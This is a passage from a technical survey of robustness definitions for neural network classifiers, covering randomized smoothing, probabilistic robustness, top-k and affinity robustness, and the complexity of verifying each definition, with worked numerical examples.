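The same argument connects the two figures for the flat boundary. With σ = 1/28, the classifier kept its class in all but about 1 in 100 million draws, so Φ⁻¹(p) is 5.6 and the radius is 5.6/28 = 0.2, exactly the distance to the boundary. To guarantee a radius of 1 with such weak noise, the failure probability would have to be about 10⁻¹⁷², which is too small to measure. Smoothing therefore needs stronger noise. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a 784-pixel image has a typical length of 14, about twelve times the radius of 1.16, and h has to give the same answer on 99% of the noisy copies.

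Zhao's survey *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) does not count randomized smoothing as probabilistic robustness, because smoothing aims to certify a safe radius. That classification fits the guarantee, which covers every perturbation within the radius, even though the method finds the radius by measuring a probability.

The guarantee applies to g, not to h. Suppose h misclassifies every input within 0.1 of x but is right everywhere else nearby. Adding noise of length 14 almost always moves x out of this region, so g classifies x correctly and with a large radius, even though h gets x wrong. The guarantee also doesn't require g to be right. Like the predicted-class version of CR, it only ensures that the predicted class stays constant within the radius.

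Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence. If 990 of 1,000 noisy copies vote for the same class, Hoeffding's inequality gives p ≥ 0.931 with 99.9% confidence, which reduces the radius from 1.16 to 0.74. With the same vote share among 100,000 copies, the radius is 1.07. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of at most about 1.9. At this confidence level, up to one in 1,000 certificates could be wrong on average, whereas a deterministic proof has no sampling error.

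The guarantee also depends on the norm. Gaussian noise gives an L2 radius, and an L∞ ball of radius ε in n dimensions fits inside an L2 ball only if the L2 radius is at least ε√n. For MNIST's 784 pixels, the radius of 1.16 therefore covers L∞ perturbations only up to about 0.042, roughly a seventh of the 0.3 that Robey and colleagues use. For CIFAR-10, it covers them only up to about 0.021, compared with the usual 0.031.

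### Why tolerating 1% of perturbations costs so little accuracy

Robey and colleagues argue that worst-case training sacrifices accuracy to guard against a few rare perturbations. They prove this for two classes of normally distributed inputs, with perturbations drawn uniformly from an L2 ball. For any fixed ρ above 0, the gap between the lowest risk a linear classifier can achieve and the lowest possible ordinary error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of dimensions, n, grows. The gap does not disappear when ρ = 0.

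Suppose the classes are equally common, have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and have means that lie 2 from the boundary. The ordinary error is 2.3%, and the adversarial risk at radius 1 is 15.9%. In 784 dimensions, the risk is only 2.8% if errors on 1% of the perturbations are tolerated.

Requiring a classifier to withstand only 99% of perturbations nearly removes the conflict with accuracy, because inputs can be much closer to the decision boundary. Nearly all of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any flat surface through its centre. In 784 dimensions, 99% of the perturbations in a ball of radius 1 move the input less than 0.083 towards a flat boundary. An input therefore passes if it is at least 0.083 from the boundary, whereas the worst-case definition requires a distance of 1. The weaker requirement suits random perturbations, but an attacker can push an input that only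 just passes to the boundary with a perturbation 8.3% of the maximum size.

Probabilistic robustness can also be easier to learn. Robey and colleagues construct classes of rules for which the worst-case definition requires many more examples than the probabilistic one. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack fell from 67.3% on training images to 40.1% on test images, while a noise-trained network's accuracy under noise fell only from 98.1% to 92.4%.

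Zhao argues from safety engineering that the risk need not be zero, only below a threshold. Safety standards already limit how often a system may fail, for example by capping the probability that an emergency shutdown fails when needed. However, a network's score does not yet give a failure rate for the whole system, and Zhao considers it an open question how to derive one rigorously.

Failures rare enough to satisfy such limits are hard to measure. If 1,000 random perturbations cause no error, the failure probability could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. If a test for ρ = 1% uses 100 perturbations and permits one failure, an input with a true failure probability of 2% passes about 40% of the time. Zhao describes better estimators, including multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of 1 in 100 million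 can be split into eight steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10.

### What the 2025 benchmark measured

Zhang and colleagues conclude from *PRBench* that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and they suggest that training methods designed specifically for probabilistic robustness may have limited practical use. The table gives their results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The percentages in the last column are calculated from their figures. An image counts as robust if the network classifies it correctly under at least 99% of uniform perturbations at radius 0.03.

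| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Robust images among those classified correctly | Robust images among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0% | 92.6% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 46.3% | 98.0% | 82.2% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 98.2% | 84.8% |

(AT-PR is a form of adversarial training that looks for adversarial examples surrounded by the largest region of other adversarial examples.)

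The conclusion depends on leaving out the images that the network misclassifies without any noise. Adversarial training beats noise training by three percentage points on the remaining images, but it is seven points behind on all images because its accuracy without noise is ten points lower.

Zhang and colleagues exclude misclassified images because they consider consistently giving the wrong answer not to be meaningful robustness. Robey and colleagues include these images, which Zhang and colleagues treat as an inconsistency and correct. But the formula used by Robey and colleagues compares the prediction with the true label, so an image that the network consistently gets wrong already counts as a failure. If misclassified images are excluded, a network that labels every CIFAR-10 image "ship" counts as robust on every remaining image, even though it classifies only a tenth of the dataset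 correctly.

This difference explains much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers. When Robey and colleagues counted all test images, their CVaR method made 88.6% of them robust to 99% of perturbations, compared with 82.3% for adversarial training. However, the CVaR network classified only 0.7% of images correctly under attack. In *PRBench*, CVaR also beats adversarial training when all images count, but only by one point.

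Adversarial training does better than noise training when the noise is stronger than expected. At a radius of 0.1, uniform noise left the predicted class unchanged for an average of 82.3% of correctly classified images with the noise-trained network and 96.6% with the adversarially trained one. Multiplying these figures by each network's ordinary accuracy shows that about 78% and 81% of all images are still classified correctly under noise. AT-PR reaches about 84%, but training it took 160 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for adversarial training and 3 for noise training.

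## What happens to a guarantee when its parameters are loosened

A certificate of robustness at radius 0.1 is also valid at 0.05 only if the definition of robustness is monotone under relaxation, meaning that a network that is robust at one radius is robust at every smaller one. A manufacturer may rely on this when it certifies a network once, at a radius that suits its noisiest sensor, and then uses the network with better sensors. A program that looks for the largest safe radius also relies on it if it tries one value and then goes higher or lower depending on the result.

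### Smaller radii and wider limits

CR, SCR, SR and LR all require some condition to hold at every x′ in the ε-ball. If ε′ is smaller than ε, every input within ε′ of x is also within ε of x, so the condition holds there too. It also holds on any other subset of the original perturbation set, such as the inputs that remain when pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Adversarial risk can't rise when the radius shrinks, whichever label the perturbed prediction is compared with, because any adversarial input within ε′ is also within ε.

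A guarantee also still holds when its other parameters are loosened. Scores that move by at most δ also move by at most any larger δ′, and scores that move by at most L times the distance also move by at most L′ times the distance for any larger L′. If the true class's score stays above η, it also stays above any lower η′.

A looser guarantee can have fewer consequences, though. SCR, for example, no longer guarantees the predicted class once η falls below 0.5.

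If SR holds with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, it also holds at radius 0.05 with δ = 0.2, but not necessarily with δ = 0.1, because the score might move by the full 0.2 within a distance of 0.01 and then stay flat. Using the margin to show that the class is safe requires a margin above 2δ. For an input with a margin of 0.3, δ = 0.1 would be small enough but δ = 0.2 is not, so this SR guarantee does not show that the class is safe even at radius 0.05. LR with L = 2 does, because it limits the change in scores to 0.2 within a distance of 0.1 and to 0.1 within 0.05.

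### From one norm to another

A guarantee under one norm also covers some perturbations under every other norm. For a perturbation r of n numbers,

$$\|r\|_\infty \ \le\ \|r\|_2 \ \le\ \|r\|_1 \ \le\ \sqrt{n}\,\|r\|_2 \ \le\ n\,\|r\|_\infty$$

At radius 0.1, the L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball, which lies inside the L∞ ball. CR under L∞ at 0.1 therefore implies CR under L2 and L1 at 0.1. CR under L2 or L1 also implies CR under L∞, but only at a smaller radius, which shrinks as the number of inputs grows. For an image of 784 pixels, a guarantee under L2 at 0.1 covers L∞ perturbations only up to 0.0036, and one under L1 at 0.1 covers them only up to 0.00013.

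How much this conversion loses depends on the classifier. The four-pixel classifier withstands L1 perturbations of up to 0.3, since changing any pixel changes the difference between its two scores by the same amount. Dividing by √4 and by 4 gives radii of 0.15 under L2 and 0.075 under L∞, which are exactly the true ones. But if a classifier of 784-pixel images depends on a single pixel, and that pixel is 0.1 away from the value at which the class changes, the true radius is 0.1 under all three norms, while the conversion from L2 to L∞ gives only 0.0036.

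Two guarantees together can cover more than either does alone. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, calculated what follows under other norms if a classifier keeps its class in both an L1 ball and an L∞ ball. Suppose the radii are 1 and 0.1 and the image has 784 pixels. A perturbation outside both balls has to change some pixel by more than 0.1 and all pixels together by more than 1. The shortest way to do this is to move one pixel by 0.1 and spread the remaining 0.9 evenly over the other 783. The L2 length of that change is

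$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + \frac{0.9^2}{783}} \approx 0.105$$

which is hardly better than the 0.1 that the L∞ guarantee gives by itself.

For a classifier with a flat boundary, the L2 radius is about 0.316, three times as large. If both balls lie on one side of the boundary, so does every point on a line between them. The guarantee therefore extends to their convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains both. ReLU networks consist of linear pieces, so the larger radius also holds for them as long as both balls fit inside one piece. For this reason, Croce and Hein train networks to have large pieces around the training images. Using the convex hull can increase the L2 radius by a factor of up to about 3.8 for 784 inputs and 5.3 for 3,072.

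In ordinary networks, with the radii that Croce and Hein used, no adversarial example found by an L1 or L∞ attack lay in both the L1 ball and the L∞ ball. According to *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021), robustness in both balls is not enough by itself to guarantee robustness within the usual L2 radius of 0.5.

### A smaller radius with a larger share of errors

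Probabilistic definitions tolerate errors on a set share of random perturbations. A classifier that satisfies such a definition still satisfies it when the tolerance is raised, but may fail it when the radius ε is reduced. Suppose the input is a single number, perturbations are uniform between −ε and ε, and the classifier is wrong only when the perturbation lies between 0.05 and 0.10. It is wrong on 5% of perturbations at ε = 0.50 but on 25% at ε = 0.10, so with a 10% tolerance it satisfies the definition at the larger radius and fails at the smaller one.

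| Radius ε | Range of perturbations | Share with errors | Within a 10% tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 | 0% | Yes |
| 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.10 | 25% | No |
| 0.50 | −0.50 to 0.50 | 5% | Yes |

The classifier's error rate exceeds the tolerance at every radius between 0.0625 and 0.25. Enlarging the ball beyond 0.10 adds only perturbations that the classifier handles correctly, which lowers the error rate. Someone who certifies this classifier at 0.50 and then uses it where perturbations reach only 0.10 gets five times the measured error rate. A search for the largest safe radius would also miss the failure if it started at 0.50.

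There is a bound on how much worse a smaller ball can be. In n dimensions, the ball of radius ε′ takes up a share (ε′/ε)ⁿ of the volume of the larger one. In the worst case, all the errors lie inside it, so

$$\text{share at } \varepsilon' \ \le\ \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon'}\right)^{n} \times \text{share at } \varepsilon$$

In the one-dimensional case, an error share of 5% at radius 0.50 can rise to at most 5 × 5% = 25% at radius 0.10, and it does reach 25%. With 784 pixels, halving the radius multiplies the bound by about 10²³⁶, so even an error share of one in a billion at radius 0.10 puts no limit on the share at radius 0.05.

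When the radius shrinks to zero, only the original input is left. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, points out that a probabilistic definition can count a behaviour as robust at an input where the classifier does not show that behaviour. For example, a classifier that is wrong only within 0.01 of the original input fails on 2% of perturbations at radius 0.50 and on all of them at radius 0.01. Worst-case definitions rule this out because the ball around the original input includes that input.

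Requiring the error share to stay within the tolerance at every radius up to ε restores monotonicity. The example then fails at radius 0.50 because it fails at 0.10. However, this requirement means a tester has to measure the error share at many radii.

### Why top-1 robustness does not imply top-2 robustness

Some adversarial examples are more serious than others. A network that mistakes a leopard for a jaguar makes an understandable error, and if a photograph shows two objects, either label may be acceptable. For such tasks people often measure top-k accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the k highest scores. Raising k can only make this easier, since a prediction that is correct under top-1 accuracy is also correct under top-2 accuracy.

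Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, show that the obvious counterpart for robustness does not behave this way. Let Fᵏ(x) be the set of the k classes with the highest scores at x. A classifier is top-k robust at x if this set stays the same throughout the ball:

$$\forall x':\ \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ F^k(x') = F^k(x)$$

For k = 1, top-k robustness is the predicted-class version of CR. Suppose three classes have scores of 5.0, 2.0 and 1.8, and perturbations within the radius can move each score by up to 0.5, independently of the others. The first class's score never falls below 4.5 and no other score rises above 2.5, so the classifier is top-1 robust. But the second class's score can fall to 1.5 while the third's rises to 2.3. The top two classes are then the first and third, so the classifier is not top-2 robust.

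A classifier can be top-2 robust without being top-1 robust. With scores of 3.0, 2.8 and 1.0, for example, the first two classes can swap places, but the third can't overtake either of them. Top-k robustness requires a gap between the classes ranked k and k + 1, so raising k changes which two classes must be separated but doesn't reduce the gap required between them.

An earlier definition, from *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019), avoids the problem by following a single class. It requires a given label to stay among the top k throughout the ball. A label in the top k is also in the top k + 1, so a guarantee for k also holds for k + 1.

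Suppose a label gets 40% of the votes, its closest rivals get 35% and 15%, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The method guarantees that the label keeps first place within an L2 distance of about 0.033, because the strongest rival can't overtake it within that distance. To push the label out of the top two, the rival with 15% would have to overtake it as well, so the guaranteed radius grows to about 0.196. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the true label was certified at a radius of 0.5 to stay in the top 1 for 46.6% of images, in the top 3 for 57.8% and in the top 5 for 62.8%.

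Leino and Fredrikson object that this evaluation follows the true label, which nobody knows for a new image. Following the predicted class instead would keep the definition monotone. They reject this too, because the reason for looking at the top k is that any of those classes might be correct. Protecting all k classes at once leads back to top-k robustness, which is not monotone.

### Relaxed top-K and affinity robustness

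The solution is to let k vary up to a limit K. A classifier is relaxed top-K robust at x, or RTK robust, if it is top-k robust there for at least one k from 1 to K. RT1 is ordinary local robustness. Raising K only adds values of k that can satisfy the definition, so a classifier that is RTK robust at x is also robust there for any larger K. The classifier with scores of 5.0, 2.0 and 1.8 is RT2 robust because k = 1 works, and the one with 3.0, 2.8 and 1.0 is RT2 robust because k = 2 works. K has to be well below the number of classes, though. If K equals that number, every classifier passes, since the set of all classes never changes.

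The certificate extends the margin argument. For each k, the network compares every class j in the top k with every class i outside it:

$$m^k(x) = \min_{j \in F^k(x),\ i \notin F^k(x)} \big[f_j(x) - f_i(x) - \varepsilon K_{ji}\big]$$

Here K_ji bounds how fast the difference between the two scores can change. If mᵏ(x) is positive for some k up to K, the set for that k is safe. Otherwise the network abstains. In the example with scores of 5.0, 2.0 and 1.8, the difference between two scores can change by at most 1.0, so m¹(x) = 5.0 − 2.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 and m²(x) = 2.0 − 1.8 − 1.0 = −0.8. Because m¹(x) is positive, the network does not abstain.

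RTK robustness permits any group of classes, while affinity robustness permits only groups within sets that someone has approved beforehand, called affinity sets. Affinity robustness requires the top-k set to stay constant for some k and to lie inside one of these sets. For example, the image dataset CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five related classes each, which can serve as affinity sets. Adding or enlarging an affinity set can't invalidate an existing guarantee. If every affinity set contains a single class, affinity robustness is the same as local robustness.

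Leino and Fredrikson also apply this definition to ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its five outputs are hard left, left, clear of conflict, right and hard right. They make each pair of neighbouring outputs an affinity set, so the guarantee allows a perturbation to change "left" to "hard left" but never to "right".

### One k for the whole ball, or one for each perturbed input

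The formula that Leino and Fredrikson print for RTK robustness differs from their description of it. The formula is

$$\forall x':\ \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \exists k \le K:\ F^k(x') = F^k(x)$$

Read literally, this allows a different k for each x′. In their prose, the network outputs a set of labels that stays the same throughout the ball, which requires a single k:

$$\exists k \le K\ \ \forall x':\ \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ F^k(x') = F^k(x)$$

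Suppose classes 1, 2 and 3 have scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.6, and each score can move by up to 0.15. Class 2 can swap places with either class 1 or class 3, but class 3 can't overtake class 1. Apart from ties, three orders are possible.

| Order of the classes | Top class | Top two |
|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 (the original input) | {1} | {1, 2} |
| 1-3-2 | {1} | {1, 3} |
| 2-1-3 | {2} | {1, 2} |

The printed formula holds for K = 2, because an input with the order 1-3-2 has the same top class as the original and one with the order 2-1-3 has the same top two. The single-k version fails, because the order 2-1-3 rules out k = 1 and the order 1-3-2 rules out k = 2. The network therefore has no set of one or two labels that it could keep outputting throughout the ball.

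The printed formula still guarantees that the predicted class at x′ is one of the top K classes at the original input x. That class belongs to Fᵏ(x′), which equals Fᵏ(x) for some k up to K. In the example, the network never predicts class 3. This may be enough for a user who only wants to exclude absurd answers, but it is weaker than guaranteeing a stable set.

The mismatch does not affect the certificates. The network sets k from the scores at x alone, and the proof in the appendix uses that k for the whole ball, so every certified input satisfies the stronger version. But an attack or verifier written from the printed formula would accept the example above. The printed formula for affinity robustness has the same problem.

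### What the looser definitions gained

Leino and Fredrikson trained networks for the different guarantees at an L2 radius of 0.141. EuroSAT is a set of satellite images in ten classes of land use, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the network gives a certificate and the answer is correct. (The standard figures for Tiny-ImageNet come from the earlier work on abstaining networks by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson.)

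| Dataset | Guarantee | Certified accuracy | Images rejected | Accuracy without certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Standard | 74.9% | 20.4% | 86.2% |
| EuroSAT | Affinity (highway, river) | 79.8% | 17.0% | 91.7% |
| EuroSAT | Affinity (highway, river, crops) | 81.9% | 15.1% | 93.0% |
| EuroSAT | RT3 | 90.8% | 7.3% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 28.1% | 64.0% | 47.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Affinity (superclasses) | 32.3% | 59.9% | 52.0% |
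| CIFAR-100 | RT5 | 36.0% | 56.2% | 70.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Standard | 22.4% | 63.9% | 34.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | RT5 | 27.7% | 44.7% | 53.7% |

The definition of a correct answer changes from row to row. For RTK robustness, an answer counts as correct if the true class is anywhere in the largest certified set of up to K labels. An image can therefore count as correct under RT5 even if the network ranks the true class fifth. The last column shows the effect. On CIFAR-100, accuracy without certificates rises by 23 percentage points from the standard network to the RT5 network, because it is now top-5 accuracy, while certified accuracy rises by only 8 points. The gap widens from 19 to 35 points.

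On EuroSAT the looser standard seems justified. Each image has one label, but a picture labelled "highway" may show a road through farmland or across a river. The standard network rejected 39% of the highway images, and the RT3 network certified 72% of those. Many of the certified label sets made sense, such as "highway" and "annual crop" for a road through a field. Allowing only a few such confusions, among highways, rivers and two kinds of crop, recovered about 44% of the gain from RT3.

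There is also some evidence that training for a looser goal produced better networks, even by the original, strict top-1 test. On CIFAR-100, the RT5 network gave a top-1 guarantee to 5% of the images that the standard network had rejected. However, other images may have lost their top-1 guarantee, and the 5% does not account for them.

The comparison with superclasses is more convincing. Of the images that the RT5 network certified, 78% had a set of labels that fitted inside one superclass, although the network was not trained to respect superclasses. The other 22% would fail under superclass affinity. If training for superclasses made no difference, requiring superclass affinity would raise the rejection rate by 16%, from 56.2% to about 65%. The network trained for superclasses rejected 59.9%, only 6% more than the RT5 network. It also certified 34% of the images for which the RT5 network's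 set did not fit a superclass. Rejection rates don't depend on the true labels, so the generous way of counting correct answers can't explain this result.

### Coarser labels in a fixed hierarchy

Later work loosens the label itself. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) covers networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. When a pixel's class is unstable, the method certifies a coarser label from a hierarchy, such as "vehicle" when it can't certify "car". It abstains on significantly fewer pixels than the best earlier method for segmentation.

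A robustness guarantee for fine labels always carries over to coarser ones, because the coarse label depends only on the fine one. If a pixel is labeled "car" throughout the perturbation ball, it is also labeled "vehicle" throughout. A guarantee for the top class does not carry over to the top-2 set, because the set also depends on the second-ranked class and can change while the top class stays the same.

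The paper also scores methods with its own measure, Certified Information Gain, which gives less credit for a coarse label than for a fine one and equals certified accuracy if the hierarchy has only one level. A method therefore can't get a high score just by certifying that every pixel shows "something". The RTK figures have no such correction.

### A neighbourhood of unstated size

Loosening the radius as far as possible leads to a definition with no radius at all. Hornischer distinguishes uniform robustness, which requires the same ε at every input, from non-uniform robustness, which requires only some positive ε that may differ from input to input:

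$$\exists\, \varepsilon > 0\ \ \forall x':\ \|x'-x\| < \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ h(x') = h(x)$$

A set is open if it contains a small ball around each of its points. The definition therefore requires x to lie in an open set on which the predicted class is constant. The predicted-class version of CR implies this at any positive radius.

The definition has two advantages. It can fail only at inputs on a decision boundary, whereas a definition with a fixed radius also fails near one. It also does not depend on the norm, because every ball under one norm contains a smaller ball under any other.

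If a classifier counts as robust at an input whenever its answer stays the same within some radius, however small, then almost every classifier is robust almost everywhere. Hornischer gives the example of a network that recognises stop signs and answers "yes" when its score exceeds 0.9. The score changes continuously with the image, so even if it is 0.9001, it stays above 0.9 within some distance of that image. Every "yes" is therefore robust, however the network was trained. A one-dimensional classifier with its boundary at 0.52 is also robust at every input except 0.52 itself, including 0.5199999. Hornischer concludes that the definition is too weak, since a radius below the precision of a computer is useless. However, requiring a minimum radius for all inputs would bring back uniform robustness and its problems.

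Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, keep the definition but change which sets count as open, and they use no numerical threshold. Instead, a modeller marks the clear examples of a class, and the marked regions generate the smallest possible family of open sets. In their example with images of digits, the modeller marks three of five eights as clear. Those three are robustly classified as eights, while the two badly written ones are not. No seven is robust, because the modeller marked none.

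This avoids calling every classification robust, but the result depends on the modeller's choices. Adding open sets can only make more classifications robust, and if every set is open, all of them are. The classifier must also stay constant in the marked regions under the perturbations of interest, but the definition includes no test for this. Pichler and Tagliaferri suggest training a network on the additional labels to approximate the regions. They leave to future work a measure of how robust a classification is.

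With the ordinary open sets, every classification of an image stored with 8 bits per pixel is robust. Two different images differ by at least 1/255 in some pixel, so an L∞ ball with a smaller radius contains only the original image, and the class is trivially constant on it. No attack can refute the claim of robustness, because the definition still holds with a smaller radius. If someone finds an adversarial image at a distance of 0.004, for example, a radius of 0.003 still satisfies it.

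## Which definitions a verifier can check

A verifier takes in a network and constraints on its input and output, then searches for an input that meets the input constraints and produces an output that meets the output constraints. To check a robustness definition, the user therefore has to write constraints that describe a counterexample. If the verifier proves that none exists, the network satisfies the definition. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that VNN-LIB, the standard query language, supports only this kind of search, so users have to negate every "for all" statement by hand.

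### CR, SR and LR for a network with two neurons

Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, give a network small enough to check on paper. It has one input x, two ReLU neurons and two scores:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x+1)$$

$$f_0 = 2h_1 + h_2 + 1, \qquad f_1 = -h_1 + h_2 + 2$$

At x = 0 the scores are 2 and 3, so the network predicts class 1. (The paper prints 1 and 3, but its weights give 2 and 3.) Suppose class 1 is correct and the radius is 1, so x′ can be anything from −1 to 1.

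| Definition | A counterexample is an x′ in the ball where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CR | f₀ is at least as high as f₁ | None exists |
| SR | f₀ or f₁ is more than δ away from its value at 0 | None exists if δ is at least 2 |
| LR | f₀ or f₁ is more than L·\|x′\| away from its value at 0 | None exists if L is at least 2 |

CR holds because the first neuron outputs 0 throughout the ball, so f₁ exceeds f₀ by exactly 1. The difference shrinks only beyond x′ = 1 and reaches 0 at x′ = 4/3, so CR holds at every radius below 4/3. With more than two classes, the query is whether any other class scores at least as high as the true one.

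For SR, the scores at 0 are fixed at 2 and 3, so the verifier checks whether any x′ satisfies at least one of four inequalities: f₀ > 2 + δ, f₀ < 2 − δ, f₁ > 3 + δ or f₁ < 3 − δ. At x′ = 1 both scores have risen by 2, so SR fails for any δ below 2.

A tool that only checks CR can also check SR. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* shows how to do this by adding a layer to the network. If the scores f₀ and f₁ are 2 and 3 at the original input, the new layer outputs f₀ − 2, 2 − f₀, f₁ − 3, 3 − f₁ and the constant δ. The constant is the highest of these five outputs, or tied for highest, exactly when neither score has moved by more than δ.

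LR is harder to write down because the permitted movement depends on x′. Under L∞ the condition is still linear. A score moves by more than L times the distance exactly when it moves by more than L·|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| for every input i, which gives two linear inequalities per input. But the query has to relate outputs to inputs, and some tools and formats do not allow this. A benchmark described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on an annual contest between verifiers, avoids the problem with an extra connection that copies the inputs into the output layer. Kessler and colleagues, whose glider study replaced LR with a fixed limit, found that some verifiers also do not accept constraints between different inputs. They consider Marabou one of the most general tools in this respect.

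### Softmax, true labels and averages

CR does not need a softmax, because a softmax never changes the order of the scores. SCR does, since its threshold applies to a probability. Marabou could not handle a softmax, which is why Casadio and colleagues clamped the scores instead. A condition on the unnormalised scores would have stayed closer to the definition. For K classes, the probability of the true class y exceeds η if

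$$f_y(x') - f_j(x') \ >\ \ln\frac{(K-1)\,\eta}{1-\eta} \qquad \text{for every } j \ne y$$

With two classes and η = 0.52, this means a lead of more than 0.08, which is both necessary and sufficient. With ten classes, a lead of 2.28 over every other class is sufficient, though a smaller lead may also be enough. In the small network the lead is 1 throughout the ball, so class 1 keeps a probability of 73% and SCR holds. Some newer tools can bound a softmax directly, including PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition.

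The error-region definition depends on the true class of x′, so a verifier can check it only if someone can write that class as a formula. For the one-dimensional classifier, the true class is 1 when x′ is at least 0.50 and 0 otherwise, so a counterexample is an x′ that the classifier puts in the wrong class. Nobody has such a formula for photographs, so people use the label of the original image instead, which means they are checking the corrupted-instance definition.

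Ladner and colleagues describe two other substitutes. In one benchmark, a generator network produces an image of a road scene with a vehicle at a stated distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the stated distance, which is the correct answer for every generated image as long as the generator places the vehicle correctly. In another benchmark, on the remaining life of aircraft components, engineers specify the range the answer must lie in when the sensor readings fall within certain limits.

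A query cannot express an average over the data distribution either, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of real images. One can only run the verifier on a sample and estimate the average. Probabilistic robustness has the further problem that it depends on how much of the ball fails, whereas a verifier determines only whether any of it does. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* leaves open whether the special structure of ReLU networks makes the volume of the failing part faster to compute.

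Many verifiers also need the perturbation set to be a box. For the safeNLP benchmark, researchers rewrote sentences in ways that preserve their meaning, converted them to vectors of 30 numbers, and used the smallest box that contains all versions of a sentence. A proof for the box covers those versions but not necessarily other rewordings, which may lie outside it. A counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

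### Why the definitions are equally hard in the worst case

*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* shows that verifying CR, SR, LR or global SR is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks under L∞. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and it is co-NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any co-NP-complete problem.

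Checking these definitions for a ReLU network is in co-NP because a proof that the network is not robust can be checked in polynomial time. The proof lists whether each neuron's input is above or below zero at the counterexample, and which output constraint the counterexample violates. Once these are fixed, each neuron either outputs 0 or passes its input on unchanged, so the network is linear and a linear program can find a counterexample in polynomial time.

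In the small network at radius 1.5, the right guess is that both neurons are active. Then x′ lies between 1 and 1.5, f₀ is 4x′, and f₁ is x′ + 4. The inequality 4x′ ≥ x′ + 4 holds for x′ from 4/3 to 1.5, so CR fails. Checking one guess is fast, but there can be very many guesses. A network for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu has 300 neurons, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive neurons.

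The hardness proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a formula. Each clause joins three literals by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The network has one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable, and turns it into two numbers:

$$a_i = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - \tfrac12), \qquad \bar a_i = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x_i)$$

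For each variable, the network computes two numbers. The first stands for "true" and the second for "false", and at least one of them is always 0. For each clause, the network adds the numbers for its three literals and caps the sum at 1. Let S be the total of these capped sums over all k clauses. If an assignment satisfies the formula, setting the inputs to 0 and 1 accordingly gives S = k. If no assignment does, at least one clause contributes 0 at any given input, so S never exceeds k − 1.

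Adding one neuron, g = ReLU(S − k + 1), makes this usable for all the definitions. In the ball of radius ½ around the centre, where every input is ½, g reaches 1 if the formula has a solution and is 0 everywhere if it does not. Each of the following therefore holds exactly when the formula has no solution:

- CR, for a classifier whose true class has a constant score of ½ and whose other class has the score g.
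- SR with δ = ½, because g is 0 at the centre.
- LR with L = 1, because a solution lies at distance ½ and raises g by 1.

The paper uses S itself, without the last neuron, which works for SR but not for LR. The paper's proof for LR relies on S growing linearly from the centre to the corners, but a clause with three true literals reaches its cap a third of the way out. The paper's LR property therefore fails for every formula, whether or not the formula has a solution. Adding the last neuron repairs the proof, so the result stands. It also seems to settle whether LR is co-NP-complete under L1, which the paper leaves open. With v variables, a radius of v/2 and L = 1/v give the same equivalence.

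The paper proves that global LR is at least this hard but does not list it as complete. The guessing argument appears to work for global LR too, with one guess for each of the two inputs.

Under L2, the ball consists of all perturbations whose squared components sum to at most ε². This constraint is not linear, so the linear programming argument no longer applies. The paper suggests that such problems may belong to a harder class, ∃ℝ, which concerns systems of polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers. For CR, the obstacle seems to come only from the proof, because once the side of each neuron is fixed, finding the closest misclassified input is a convex quadratic program, which can also be solved in polynomial time. SR with Euclidean distances on both sides is less clear, because its counterexamples lie outside a ball of outputs, and that region is not convex.

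### Why they are not equally hard in practice

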